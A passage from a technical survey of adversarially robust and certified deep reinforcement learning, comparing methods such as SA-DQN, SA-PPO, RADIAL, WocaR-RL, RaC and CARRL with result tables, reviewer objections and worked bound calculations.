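| SA-DQN, relaxation | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 44,638 / 44,732 |
| Certification rate, SA-DQN with relaxation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.475 |

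The relaxation version lost almost no return under attack in any game, and increasing the attack to 50 steps did not make it more effective. Clean return dropped most clearly on Freeway, by 12%. On RoadRunner, clean return fell by about 2%, far less than the variation between episodes.

The other three methods had a certification rate of 0.0 in every game because their training did not encourage narrow bounds. This included games where the search-based SA-DQN resisted the attack.

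On RoadRunner, the program could certify fewer than half of the agent's actions even for the relaxation version, yet the PGD attack did not lower the return. The bounds may be too loose to certify the other actions, or the attack may be too weak to change them. PGD also does not search for the action that would lower the return the most, and some changes of action may be harmless. The section on CROP discusses how much return an episode can still lose when the certification rate is below 1.

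Any useful policy has to switch actions somewhere, and no observation within ε of a switch can have a certificate. A Pong policy can still reach a rate of 1.000 because screens that require different actions normally differ by much more than ε. If the ball moves by one pixel, the brightness there usually changes by far more than one level. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so its controller's observations have no such gaps between them.

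Zhang and colleagues also compare SA-DQN with the student networks of Fischer and colleagues. The student did better on Freeway, scoring 32.5 under attack compared with 30.0 for SA-DQN, but it scored only 191 on BankHeist and 5,753 on RoadRunner. The comparison is uneven because the student faced a weaker, four-step attack. The student was also trained on attacked images, so its scores are little evidence of how well certified imitation works.

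### Results on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues used robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator for continuous control. Walker2d has two legs, and Humanoid has a whole body described by 376 numbers. The budget applies to normalised observations, so ε = 0.075 allows each number to change by up to 7.5% of its standard deviation.

Each agent faced five attacks. One was random noise. The critic attack searched for the observation with the lowest estimated value. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searched for the observation that causes the largest KL divergence, which the penalty limits. The robust Sarsa (RS) attack first learned a new Q-function for the finished policy, then searched for the observation that triggers the action with the lowest Q-value. The last attack combined RS and MAD. The table gives the clean return and the lowest of the five attacked returns.

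| | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Humanoid, ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO with half the steps attacked | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| SA-PPO, SGLD | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Both versions of SA-PPO improved the return under attack on every robot. But on Hopper the attacks still cut the return by more than half, and stronger learned adversaries have since lowered the returns of such agents further.

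On Humanoid the clean return rose too, and it still did when Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with each method. They suggest that the penalty can help learning even without an attacker. Ordinary PPO was sensitive to its settings on this robot. It reached only about 2,000 with the published settings and needed retuning to reach about 5,000, whereas SA-PPO did well with both settings.

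SGLD did better than relaxation under attack on all three robots, possibly because loose bounds penalise harmless weights. This is weak evidence of a general advantage, because the table shows only one agent per method and robot, and on Walker2d a single agent's returns varied between episodes by more than the gap between the two methods. In the SA-DDPG results, which are medians of 11 agents, SGLD did better on three tasks and relaxation on two. On InvertedPendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, the relaxation agent kept the full return of 1,000 under all five attacks, while the SGLD agent's return fell to 423.

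Training on attacked inputs, the usual remedy in image classification, worked very badly for PPO. With half the steps attacked, the agents barely learned to move, and with all steps attacked they did even worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. In image classification, an attacked picture keeps its correct label. A reinforcement learning agent has to discover good actions from its rewards, and attacks during training also affect which states it reaches. For example, a half-trained robot that falls over after a few steps collects no experience of walking. SA-PPO avoids this problem by not attacking the training episodes.

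The critic attack they used for this training was also poorly suited to it. Because PPO learns no Q-function, the attack shows the agent a state with a low value, and the agent's response to that state may still suit the true one. On Walker2d, the attack lowered the return of ordinary PPO only from 4,620 to 4,589. Training against it would probably have done little to make an agent resistant to the RS attack.

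### Small shifts and large losses

Zhang and colleagues use relaxation mainly to optimise the penalty and describe the resulting certificates as a bonus. For their DDPG agents, they computed a proven limit on how far the action could shift, averaged over 50 episodes. Each component of the action lies between −1 and 1.

| | Proved limit on the shift, DDPG | Proved limit on the shift, SA-DDPG | SA-DDPG return, clean / attacked |
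|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.972 | 0.181 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Hopper | 2.612 | 0.050 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.992 | 0.787 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Reacher | 1.491 | 0.202 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| Walker2d | 2.484 | 0.169 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

The SA-DDPG agents here are the ones trained with relaxation. The penalty made the bounds 7 to 52 times smaller, except on InvertedPendulum. The true improvement is probably larger, because Zhang and colleagues used a tighter method for the ordinary agents than for the SA-DDPG agents.

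But a small limit did not prevent attacks from lowering the return. Hopper has the smallest limit in the table, 0.050 on average, but the RS+MAD attack cut its return by 62%. InvertedPendulum has by far the largest limit among the SA-DDPG agents, and none of the five attacks lowered its return. Hopper, a one-legged robot, can apparently lose its balance through a series of small errors in the wrong direction, while InvertedPendulum's cart has time to correct larger ones.

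The attacks on SA-PPO suggest the same. The Hopper agent trained with relaxation still earned 3,443 under MAD, which makes the action shift as far as possible, but only 1,236 under RS, which looks for the most harmful shift. A conference reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked why RS did more damage, given that MAD maximises the quantity that training minimises. This is probably because the penalty leaves only small shifts for MAD to find, while RS can still pick the most harmful of them.

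For PPO, the certificate is an upper bound on the KL divergence. On Hopper, SA-PPO reduced it from 32 to 0.12, which corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.20. However, when γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss of return is useless for distances above about 0.01. On Humanoid, the KL bound fell from 925,140 to 3.5, a distance of about 0.82, which still allows the attacker to change the action distribution almost completely. Yet this agent's return was 4,690 under attack, compared with 6,401 without one, so it may be much more robust than anyone can prove. A larger penalty weight would tighten these bounds but reduce clean return.

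### What the reviewers questioned

All four reviewers thought the problem important, and the conference NeurIPS accepted the paper. One reviewer objected that the penalty was not new. Virtual adversarial training, which Takeru Miyato and others proposed for classifiers in 2015, uses the same penalty. The reviewer wanted to see several such smoothing methods compared. Zhang and colleagues answer in the published paper that their theory justifies the penalty for reinforcement learning, which the earlier work did not address. According to Andam and colleagues, another group independently proposed the same penalty for reinforcement learning in 2020 to learn smoother policies.

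Another reviewer said the paper lacked results across training runs, an analysis of the computation required and tests with different perturbation budgets. The published version includes repeated runs for the robot tasks, training times for Atari and tests of the PPO agents at several budgets. It does not explain the choice of main budgets, which range from 0.05 standard deviations on Walker2d to 1.5 on Reacher. An error of 1.5 standard deviations leaves the policy with only a rough estimate of the target's position, so part of the reward lost under attack on Reacher may be due to missing information that no policy could make up for.

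A third objection was that the experiments did not measure safety, although the paper cites safety as a motivation. Episode return does not distinguish a robot that walks slowly from one that walks well and then falls.

The remaining reviewer asked about tasks in which a good policy has to change sharply between nearby states. In such tasks the penalty would work against the reward, and the reviewer expected clean return to fall substantially. InvertedPendulum may be a mild example, since balancing a pole requires a quick response to small changes in its angle. The SA-DDPG agent kept its full clean return there, but the proved limit on its action shift fell only from 0.992 to 0.787.

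## RADIAL and WocaR-RL: training on worst-case losses and values

The penalties in SA-DQN and SA-PPO depend on how far an action can change, not on how much the change would reduce the reward. Two later methods take the reward into account. RADIAL (robust adversarial loss) trains the agent on an upper bound of its ordinary loss under attack. WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) estimates the policy's return under the worst attack and trains the policy to increase it.

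### An upper bound on the DQN loss

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, train on a weighted sum of two losses:

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × adversarial loss

They set κ to 0.8 for DQN and 0.5 for PPO, and they proposed two versions of the adversarial loss.

One version is a strict upper bound. For a recorded transition, the ordinary DQN loss is (B − Q(s, a))², where B = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives limits low(y) and high(y) on the Q-value of each action y over the whole perturbation set. The squared distance from B is always largest at one end of an interval, so the program only has to check the two ends:

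max{(B − low(a))², (B − high(a))²} + Σ over y ≠ a of max{(Q(s, y) − low(y))², (Q(s, y) − high(y))²}

The part before the sum is an upper bound on the loss under any allowed observation. The sum covers the actions the agent did not take. Their rewards are unknown, so the sum only penalises how far their Q-values can move.

If the agent using the toy network from the first section takes a1 at x = 0.5 and the target is 1.5, the ordinary loss is 0, because Q(a1) is also 1.5. With ε = 0.1, IBP puts Q(a1) between 1.0 and 2.0, which adds 0.25 to the adversarial loss, and Q(a2) between 0.7 and 0.9, which adds 0.01. The true range of Q(a1) is only 1.2 to 1.8, so the largest loss an attacker could cause is 0.09.

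In this example the adversarial loss is 0.26 even though the attacker cannot change the action, because the bound is on errors in the Q-values and the agent's behaviour depends only on their ranking.

### Penalising overlap between actions

The other version penalises an action only if its interval comes too close to that of the action taken. For each action y, the program computes

- the value gap, G(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y))
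- the overlap, O(y) = max(0, high(y) − low(a) + ½G(y))

and the adversarial loss is the sum of G(y) × O(y). If two actions are almost equally good, G is close to 0 and their intervals may overlap freely. The term ½G(y) is a safety margin. Training treats G as a constant, so the network cannot lower this loss simply by rating all actions alike.

In the toy network at ε = 0.1, G(a2) is 0.7 and the overlap is 0.9 − 1.0 + 0.35 = 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.175. The loss is positive even though the intervals do not touch, because the gap of 0.1 between them is smaller than the margin of 0.35. If Q(a2) were 1.45 with an interval of the same width, the intervals would overlap heavily, but the loss would be only about 0.03 because the attacker would gain little by switching the actions.

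SA-DQN uses the same margin for every pair of actions. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this distorts the Q-values of actions whose true values differ by less than the margin, because the network has to push them apart. On an episode of Freeway, SA-DQN consistently overestimated its future reward. A margin proportional to the value gap avoids this distortion, but raising it from half the gap to three quarters cut the clean return on RoadRunner from 44,495 to 4,870. The lower score stayed the same under every attack, so the agent had probably learned a simple routine that hardly used the screen.

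The overlap loss also gives no training signal when an exploring agent happens to take the action with the lowest Q-value, because every value gap is then 0 and so is the loss. A symmetric version without this flaw scored 1,305 instead of 1,183 on BankHeist at the largest budget, but it lowered the clean return on RoadRunner by about a fifth.

### RADIAL on Atari

Oikarinen and colleagues took DQN agents trained in the ordinary way and trained them for another 4.5 million steps, raising the perturbation budget to 1/255 over the first 4 million. The table lists the clean return, then the return under a ten-step gradient attack at 5/255, five times the training budget. The certification rates are for 1/255.

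| | BankHeist | Freeway | Pong | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 1,238 / 1,130 | 30.0 / 27.7 | 21.0 / −19.8 | 45,870 / 3,350 |
| RADIAL, strict bound | 1,319 / 1,064 | 21.8 / 21.8 | 9.9 / 1.1 | 40,815 / 0 |
| RADIAL, overlap | 1,350 / 1,183 | 33.2 / 29.1 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 44,495 / 23,820 |
| Certification rate, SA-DQN | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.602 |
| Certification rate, strict bound | 0.814 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.000 |
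| Certification rate, overlap | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.894 | 0.994 |

The strict bound is simpler to justify than the overlap loss, but it did worse in every game. On Freeway, the agent trained with it had a perfect certification rate but played poorly. On Pong, the agent trained with the overlap loss had fewer certified actions than SA-DQN, as one would expect, since the loss tolerates overlap between equally good actions.

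There is no proof at 5/255, and the scores in the table were too optimistic. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) attacked RADIAL's DQN agents with 30 gradient steps instead of ten, and also with up to 1,000 random starting points per observation. At the same budget, the return fell to −17.7 on Pong, 582 on BankHeist and 7,195 on RoadRunner.

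RADIAL trained faster than SA-DQN because it needs only IBP. Including the ordinary training, it took 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. Tighter bounds did not improve RADIAL, and on RoadRunner they lowered its clean return to 35,240. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained SA-DQN with IBP bounds, it still worked on Pong but scored 0 on BankHeist.

### Good and bad actions in PPO

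The overlap loss needs a separate output for each action, which a policy with continuous actions does not have. For PPO, Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use a strict bound on the loss. The worst an attacker can do to PPO's objective is to make good actions, those with a positive advantage, unlikely and bad ones likely. RADIAL replaces the probability of each recorded action accordingly:

- If the advantage is zero or positive, it uses the lowest probability that the bounds allow.
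- If the advantage is negative, it uses the highest.

When the policy is a normal distribution, the bounds limit its mean. The recorded action's probability density is lowest when the mean is as far from the action as the bounds allow, and highest when it is as close as they allow. In the earlier example, the toy network's first output, 1.5, is the mean of an action with σ = 0.5, and IBP puts it between 1.0 and 2.0. If the agent took the action 1.8 and it was a good action, RADIAL computes the loss as if the mean were 1.0, which cuts the action's density to a third. If the action was bad, RADIAL uses a mean of 1.8, which raises the density by 20%.

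Training then narrows the range of the mean mostly where the advantages are large. But the advantages come from episodes without an attack, so the loss does not account for the different states an attacker could lead the agent into.

On the simulated robots, Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL mainly with the MAD attack, which maximizes the change in the policy's action rather than the harm done. On Walker2d at ε = 0.075, RADIAL scored 5,252 without an attack and 4,475 under MAD, while SA-PPO scored 3,776 and 3,264. The two methods were nearly equal on Hopper. On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.15, SA-PPO scored slightly higher under attack, with 4,173 to RADIAL's 4,009. RADIAL trained for about 4.1 million steps, roughly twice as many as SA-PPO did on Walker2d and Hopper.

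They also used ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game with a perturbation budget of 1/255, then played both those levels and new ones.

| | Familiar levels, no attack | All levels, no attack | All levels, ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot, PPO | 30.2 | 26.1 | 8.5 |
| Fruitbot, RADIAL | 28.0 | 26.1 | 25.8 |
| CoinRun, PPO | 8.3 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
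| CoinRun, RADIAL | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Jumper, PPO | 8.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Jumper, RADIAL | 6.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Here "all levels" means the game's full range of levels, nearly all of which were new to the agent. Robust training lowered the score on familiar levels but lowered it little or not at all on the full range. The attack was again a short gradient search, so these scores may also be too high.

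### WocaR-RL: learning the value of the worst attack

RADIAL measures the harm of an action by its advantage, which assumes no later attacks. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, argue that a robust agent should also avoid situations where a later attack would be disastrous. In their example, one policy follows a route home close to a bomb and another follows a route well away from it. Both policies may be equally insensitive to perturbations, but a small error can be fatal only on the route near the bomb.

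WocaR-RL first finds a set of actions that an attacker might induce in each state. With finitely many actions, it computes an interval for every Q-value and includes an action if its upper limit exceeds the lower limits of all the others. In the toy network at ε = 0.1, the set contains only a1. At ε = 0.15 the intervals overlap, so the set also contains a2, although no attacker can induce a2 until ε reaches 0.175. With continuous actions, the set contains every action between the lower and upper limits of the policy's mean.

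Call this set I(s). The worst-case Q-function is the return after taking action a in state s if an attacker interferes at every later step. It satisfies

Q_wc(s, a) = average over s′ of [R + γ min over a′ in I(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′)]

This is the worst-attack equation from the three-state problem, rewritten for a deterministic policy. By choosing an observation, the attacker in effect chooses an action from I(s). Repeated substitution converges to the policy's true worst-case value if I(s) contains exactly the actions an attacker can induce. Extra actions can lower the minimum but cannot raise it, so the solution is then a lower bound on that value.

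Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to the toy network's state at x = 0.5, where the worst-case values of a1 and a2 are 10 and 4. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the backed-up value is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. At ε = 0.15, it falls to 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96 only because the bounds are loose.

WocaR-RL trains an additional network, the worst-case critic, to learn Q_wc from ordinary recorded transitions. It needs no attacked episodes, because an action has the same consequences whatever caused the agent to take it. This reduces training compared with methods that train an attacker alongside the agent, which used 5 million steps on Hopper to WocaR-RL's 2 million.

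The policy loss then favors actions with a high worst-case value. The PPO version adds a multiple of Q_wc(s, a) to each action's advantage, and the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.8 on most robots. The DQN version chooses actions with a separate Q-network, trained on targets that combine the ordinary and worst-case values of the next state.

Liang and colleagues also keep the SA penalty but give it more weight in states where the choice of action matters. For DQN, the weight is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. In Pong it is large when the ball is near the agent's paddle.

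The next table gives the clean return and the lowest return under five attacks, two of which use learned adversaries. The perturbation budgets are 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper, and 0.15 for both HalfCheetah and Ant (a four-legged robot).

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,117 / −660 | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 / 2,512 | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
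| RADIAL | 4,724 / 2,674 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,032 / 4,269 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

WocaR-RL had the highest return under attack on all four robots, but it still lost between 29% and 43% of its clean return. On Atari, with perturbations of up to 3/255, the strongest attack hardly affected its Pong agent but cut its RoadRunner return from 44,156 to 8,239.

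### How much of this is certified

Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the usual term "certified defense" for RADIAL. They consider it misleading because training cannot provide certificates for observations the agent has not yet seen. Each new observation requires computing the bounds again, and these may not yield a certificate.

In WocaR-RL, the proof covers even less. Bound propagation can prove that the attacker's options at a recorded state all lie within the set I(s), but the value assigned to those options is a learned estimate. It would be a true lower bound if the critic solved the equation exactly, which a neural network fitted to a sample of transitions does not do.

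The recorded episodes may also lack the most important experience. If the agent never steered towards the bomb, the critic's value for doing so is only a guess. With continuous actions, the program searches for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which may not reach the worst action and so may overestimate the worst-case value. Loose bounds lower the estimate while these errors can raise it, so you can't tell from the estimate alone whether it is too high or too low.

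There is also some doubt about whether the set of actions an attacker can induce is certified. The algorithm listing for the PPO version uses IBP, but the paper's implementation notes mention projected gradient descent for bounding the policy network. A gradient search may miss some of these actions, so a set built that way would not be certified.

Liang and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the return under the strongest attack they had. On Walker2d and Ant, the two rose and fell together during training, although on different scales because the program rescales rewards. This makes the critic a plausible training signal, but certifying a return would require an absolute number, and the attacked return used for comparison may be higher than the true worst case.

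### Raising the budget in stages

RADIAL and WocaR-RL raise ε gradually within one training run. Wu and Vorobeychik extended this to a series of complete training runs with increasing ε, called a curriculum. They wanted to reach ε well above 1/255, where IBP bounds become so loose that training on them directly tends to fail.

In each stage, their program makes several copies of the best agent so far and trains them at the next budget, usually one brightness level higher. It then tests the copies with and without attacks and keeps the best one for the next stage. This selection, which they call bootstrapping, prevents one bad run from spoiling all later ones. If an agent already withstands the next few budgets, the program can skip them.

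The stages can use either RADIAL's overlap loss or observations found by a gradient attack. Wu and Vorobeychik choose these observations to make the agent take an action with a low estimated value, because an attack that only changes the action may make the agent choose another that is nearly as good. The loss at such an observation is a lower bound on the worst loss, whereas RADIAL's strict version gives an upper bound.

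On BankHeist with perturbations of up to 10/255, a plain curriculum with RADIAL's loss and one run per stage had a return of 60 under attack. With up to three runs per stage, the return under attack was 1,224, close to the clean return of 1,226. At 15/255 it fell to 229, but continuing the curriculum with attacked observations raised it to 962.

On Pong, bound-based training failed at a perturbation size of 20/255, scoring −20.9, while the curriculum that trained on attacked observations kept a near-perfect score up to 25/255. The network from the bound-based curriculum had gradients close to zero almost everywhere, so it could not be trained further on attacked observations. Gradient attacks can also fail against such a network even when it is not robust, so Wu and Vorobeychik added the attacks with many random starts.

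None of these scores is a certificate, since Wu and Vorobeychik measured robustness only by attacking the agents. The method also requires a lot of training. Each run takes 4.5 million frames, so ten stages with three runs each would take 135 million.

### A common bound

Researchers had noticed that RADIAL and WocaR-RL work better with the SA penalty. Andam and colleagues offer an explanation in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that, for each method, the gap between clean and worst-case return is at most the method's objective plus a multiple of an SA-style penalty.

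For RADIAL, the proof starts from a standard identity for comparing two policies. Here they are the agent's policy without an attack and the same policy under the optimal attack. The gap equals

−1/(1 − γ) × the average advantage of the attacked actions in the states visited under attack

This is exact, but a program that trains on ordinary episodes does not know which states the agent would visit under attack. The proof therefore substitutes the states visited without an attack and adds an allowance for the difference. Let D be the average total variation distance between the clean and attacked action probabilities in the unattacked states. The two sets of visits can differ only if the actions differ, and the size of the difference is limited by γD/(1 − γ). This gives

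gap ≤ −1/(1 − γ) × (average advantage of the attacked actions in unattacked states) + αD

where α = 2γ Amax/(1 − γ)² and Amax is the largest absolute advantage. The part with the advantages is RADIAL's objective for PPO, apart from PPO's limit on the probability ratio. RADIAL's artificial probabilities, lowest for good actions and highest for bad ones, can only make this part larger, so the inequality still holds. The part with D is the SA penalty. RADIAL accounts for the immediate harm of an attacked action, and the penalty limits how far the attack can lead the agent into other states.

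The new bound can be looser than the one for the SA penalty alone. In the earlier example with γ = 0.5, an attack raises the probability of an irreversible wrong move from 0 to 0.1 and lowers the agent's expected return by about 0.73. A wrong move changes the return from 2 to −2, so its advantage is −4. RADIAL's part of the bound is 0.8 and the penalty's part is 1.6, for a total of 2.4, compared with 0.8 for the corrected SA bound.

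The result therefore gives a reason to add the penalty to RADIAL. Because the penalty bounds the gap on its own, the result gives no reason to add RADIAL when training already uses the penalty.

The corresponding bound for WocaR-RL is less informative because it only rearranges the SA bound. By the same identity, WocaR-RL's objective equals the negative of the gap, up to a constant factor, so the inequality bounds the gap by its own negative plus twice the SA bound.

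Another of their theorems supports WocaR-RL better. It shows that an update raises the worst-case return if the new policy favours actions with a high worst-case advantage and if both the policy's sensitivity and the size of the update are small enough. The SA penalty reduces this sensitivity.

WocaR-RL also needs the penalty for a simpler reason. Its policy loss treats the critic's values as fixed, so it rewards the policy for choosing safer actions but not for shrinking the set of actions an attacker can induce. In Andam and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, WocaR-RL scored as little as 185 under attack without the penalty and at least 4,444 with it.

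### Robustness as a constraint

The adjustable penalty weight that Andam and colleagues use comes from treating robustness as a constraint. Training maximises the clean return, subject to the designer's limit on the estimated loss under attack.

The program enforces the limit with a multiplier λ, which acts as the penalty weight. After each round of episodes, it updates

λ ← max(0, λ + ν × (estimated bound on the gap − permitted gap))

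where ν is a step size. If the estimated bound is 350, the permitted gap is 200 and ν is 0.001, λ rises by 0.15. Once the bound falls below 200, λ starts to shrink and the policy can concentrate on reward again.

The family is called RaC, for robustness as a constraint. RaC-SA, whose results on HalfCheetah and Hopper appeared earlier, uses the SA bound, and RaC-Radial uses the RADIAL bound. RaC-Mono requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next, rather than setting a fixed limit. It checks this with the theorem that supports WocaR-RL.

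If the program followed the theory exactly, every update would satisfy its constraint. In practice it takes the shortcuts mentioned earlier and adds a cap on λ:

- It takes the largest reward and advantage from recent episodes. The true maximum may be higher, which would make the estimated bound too low.
- It drops the terms for the change in policy between updates and relies on PPO to keep that change small. Andam and colleagues prove how far this can break the constraint, but the limit is very loose. For RaC-SA with γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, an average change of 0.01 in total variation distance allows an excess of 400, although returns cannot exceed 100.
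- It rescales the gradient of the constraint to the same length as the gradient of the return.
- It caps λ at a value between 0.05 and 1. In the theory, λ has to be free to grow until the policy satisfies the constraint.

The cap on λ probably matters a great deal. With the same γ and rewards, and a clean return of 100, a 20% tolerance permits a gap of 20. The SA bound falls below 20 only if D is below 0.001. If a policy is more sensitive than that, λ rises to the cap, and the penalty weight is then fixed again.

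The tolerance is therefore better treated as a setting to tune than as a guarantee on the return. A stricter tolerance does not always produce a more robust agent. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial earned 4,680 under the robust Sarsa attack with a tolerance of 20%, but only 888 with 10%.

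## CARRL: choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

Unlike the training methods described so far, CARRL (certified adversarial robustness for deep reinforcement learning) leaves a trained DQN's weights unchanged and alters only how the agent chooses its actions. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) proposed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for tasks such as steering a robot around pedestrians whose positions it measures imprecisely. Everett and colleagues then added a certificate and further experiments.

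### The action rule

At each step, the agent receives an observation ŝ that may be wrong by up to ε. It then

1. treats every state within ε of ŝ as a possible true state,
2. computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all these states, using convex relaxation,
3. takes the action with the highest lower bound.

Suppose the bounds come out as follows:

| | Q-value at ŝ | Bounds over all possible states |
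|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 8 | [2, 10] |
| Action 2 | 6 | [5, 7] |

An ordinary DQN agent takes action 1 because its Q-value of 8 is higher than action 2's 6. CARRL takes action 2 because it is worth at least 5 whatever the true state is, while action 1 may be worth only 2. Action 1 could be the direct path to the robot's goal, which is best if the pedestrian is where the robot sees them but leads to a collision if they are half a metre to the left.

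The rule never takes an action whose value could be q or less when another action has a lower bound above q. An ordinary DQN agent lacks this protection because a false observation can make any action look best.

### What the certificate promises

Let a be the action that CARRL takes and s the true state, which the agent does not know. The certificate limits how much better the best action at s could have been:

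Q(s, best action) − Q(s, a) ≤ max over y of high(y) − low(a)

Low and high are the lower and upper bounds on each action's Q-value. In the example, the best action is worth at most 10 and action 2 is worth at least 5, so the agent gives up at most 5 by choosing action 2.

This formula can overstate the possible loss. In the toy network at ε = 0.1, the bounds are [1.0, 2.0] for a1 and [0.7, 0.9] for a2. CARRL takes a1, which is provably the best action, but the certified bound on the loss is still 1.0 because the formula subtracts a1's lower bound from its own upper bound. Leaving the chosen action out of the maximum would fix this.

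With that correction, action 1 in the table also has a maximum loss of 5, since action 2 is worth at most 7 and action 1 at least 2. So when CARRL maximises the guaranteed value, it does not necessarily minimise the maximum loss compared with the best action.

The certificate applies only when the actual error is within ε. Normally distributed sensor noise has no upper limit, so Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of errors in one measurement. With two independent coordinates, both errors stay within their limits only about 91% of the time. If errors are also independent across steps, almost every 100-step episode will include at least one error that the certificate does not cover.

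It also treats the network's outputs as the true values of the actions. If each output may be wrong by up to α, the bounds widen by α on both sides and the certificate grows by 2α. In the example, α = 1 raises it from 5 to 7. CARRL still takes the same action, because the correction lowers every lower bound equally. Nobody knows α, and it may be large in states that rarely came up during training.

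Even with a perfect Q-function, small certified losses at each step can add up to a large loss over an episode, because the optimal Q-value of an action assumes that the agent sees the true state and acts optimally from the next step on. In the three-state problem with γ = 0.99, suppose the attacker can show any state. In each state, the right action is worth 100 and the wrong one 99. Since every state is possible, both actions have a lower bound of 99, and the certificate correctly limits the loss from either action to at most 1. But if the agent breaks this tie by always taking action 1, it stays in S1 forever and loses the entire return of 100. In general, if the certificate is at most c in every state, the discounted loss over an episode is at most c/(1 − γ), which is exactly 100 here.

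### How it differs from an action certificate

When the proof behind an action certificate fails, the agent must still act, but the failed proof doesn't show which action to take. Everett and colleagues designed CARRL for this situation. If one action's interval lies entirely above the others, CARRL and an ordinary DQN agent both take that action, so they can differ only when intervals overlap.

CARRL's action can change when the observation is perturbed. For example, a slightly different observation could raise action 1's lower bound from 2 to 5.5, and CARRL would then switch to it. The attacker can still influence the agent, but the certificate limits the harm at each step. SA-DQN instead trains the agent to keep its original action, even where another action would be safer given the uncertainty.

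Everett and colleagues also propose a version that subtracts a penalty for wide intervals, for designers who want steadier behaviour. Another version applies the rule to policies with a finite set of actions, using the scores that the network converts into probabilities. These scores are harder to interpret as guarantees because only the differences between scores at the same observation are meaningful, and the rule compares minimum scores that may come from different states.

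### Pedestrians, poles and Pong

In the collision-avoidance task, a simulated robot moves at 1 m/s and chooses among 11 heading changes of up to 30° to either side. Its reward is 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for colliding with another moving agent and 0 if it does neither. Only the other agent's position is uncertain. The attacker takes one gradient step to push the robot towards the action with the lowest Q-value.

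Attacks of up to 0.23 m made the ordinary DQN agent collide much more often. CARRL collided less often as ε rose, and its reward improved up to an ε of about 0.1 m. Lütjens and colleagues found that such values of ε reduced reward only marginally when there was no attack. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.4 m made the DQN agent collide, while CARRL with ε = 0.1 m reached its goal. The certificate did not apply in that example because the noise could exceed ε.

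In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. It earns 1 per step, up to 200, and the episode ends if the pole tilts 12°. Everett and colleagues attacked all four inputs, changing each by up to 0.075, enough to shift the pole's apparent angle by about 4°. The DQN agent's return fell from 200 to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. In the earlier experiments, random noise of up to 0.25 reduced the return from 199 to 141, and CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180.

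These attacks are fairly weak tests of CARRL because the attacker takes only one gradient step and assumes that the agent still follows the ordinary DQN rule. An attack that targeted the lower bounds might do more damage.

In the Atari Pong experiment, the attacker moves the ball down by up to seven pixels in the agent's observation, so the agent places its paddle too low. CARRL runs the network on every ball position from the observed one to ε pixels higher, then takes the action whose lowest value across those positions is highest. It did best when ε was close to the attacker's actual maximum shift. There were so few possible screens that the program could compute the exact minimum without bound propagation, but only because the designers knew that the attacker would move the ball and in which direction.

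Computing the bounds adds little time for small networks. In collision avoidance, a forward pass took 1.85 milliseconds with bounds on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.30 milliseconds without them. In cartpole, it took 0.68 milliseconds instead of 0.24.

### Too much caution

A larger ε makes the robot keep a greater distance from the other agent. When ε is above roughly 0.1 to 0.2 m, this caution loses more reward than it saves. At ε = 2 m, the robot runs away and never reaches its goal, even when the observations are perfect.

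The network is part of the problem because its Q-values are unreliable in states unlike those in training. A large set of possible states includes some of these, and running away also takes the robot into them. The bounds also get looser. For one action at a large ε, the lowest Q-value that dense sampling found was 0.3, but the computed lower bound was 0.16. Lütjens and colleagues point out that even with a perfect Q-function, the robot could freeze or flee if every action might lead to a collision from some possible state.

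CARRL is still less cautious than treating the pedestrian as larger. In the cases Everett and colleagues examined, enlarging the pedestrian to cover all possible positions gave Q-values below CARRL's lower bounds. The Q-function accounts for how the two agents move, while the enlarged pedestrian blocks the whole area at once.

### Using past observations to rule out states

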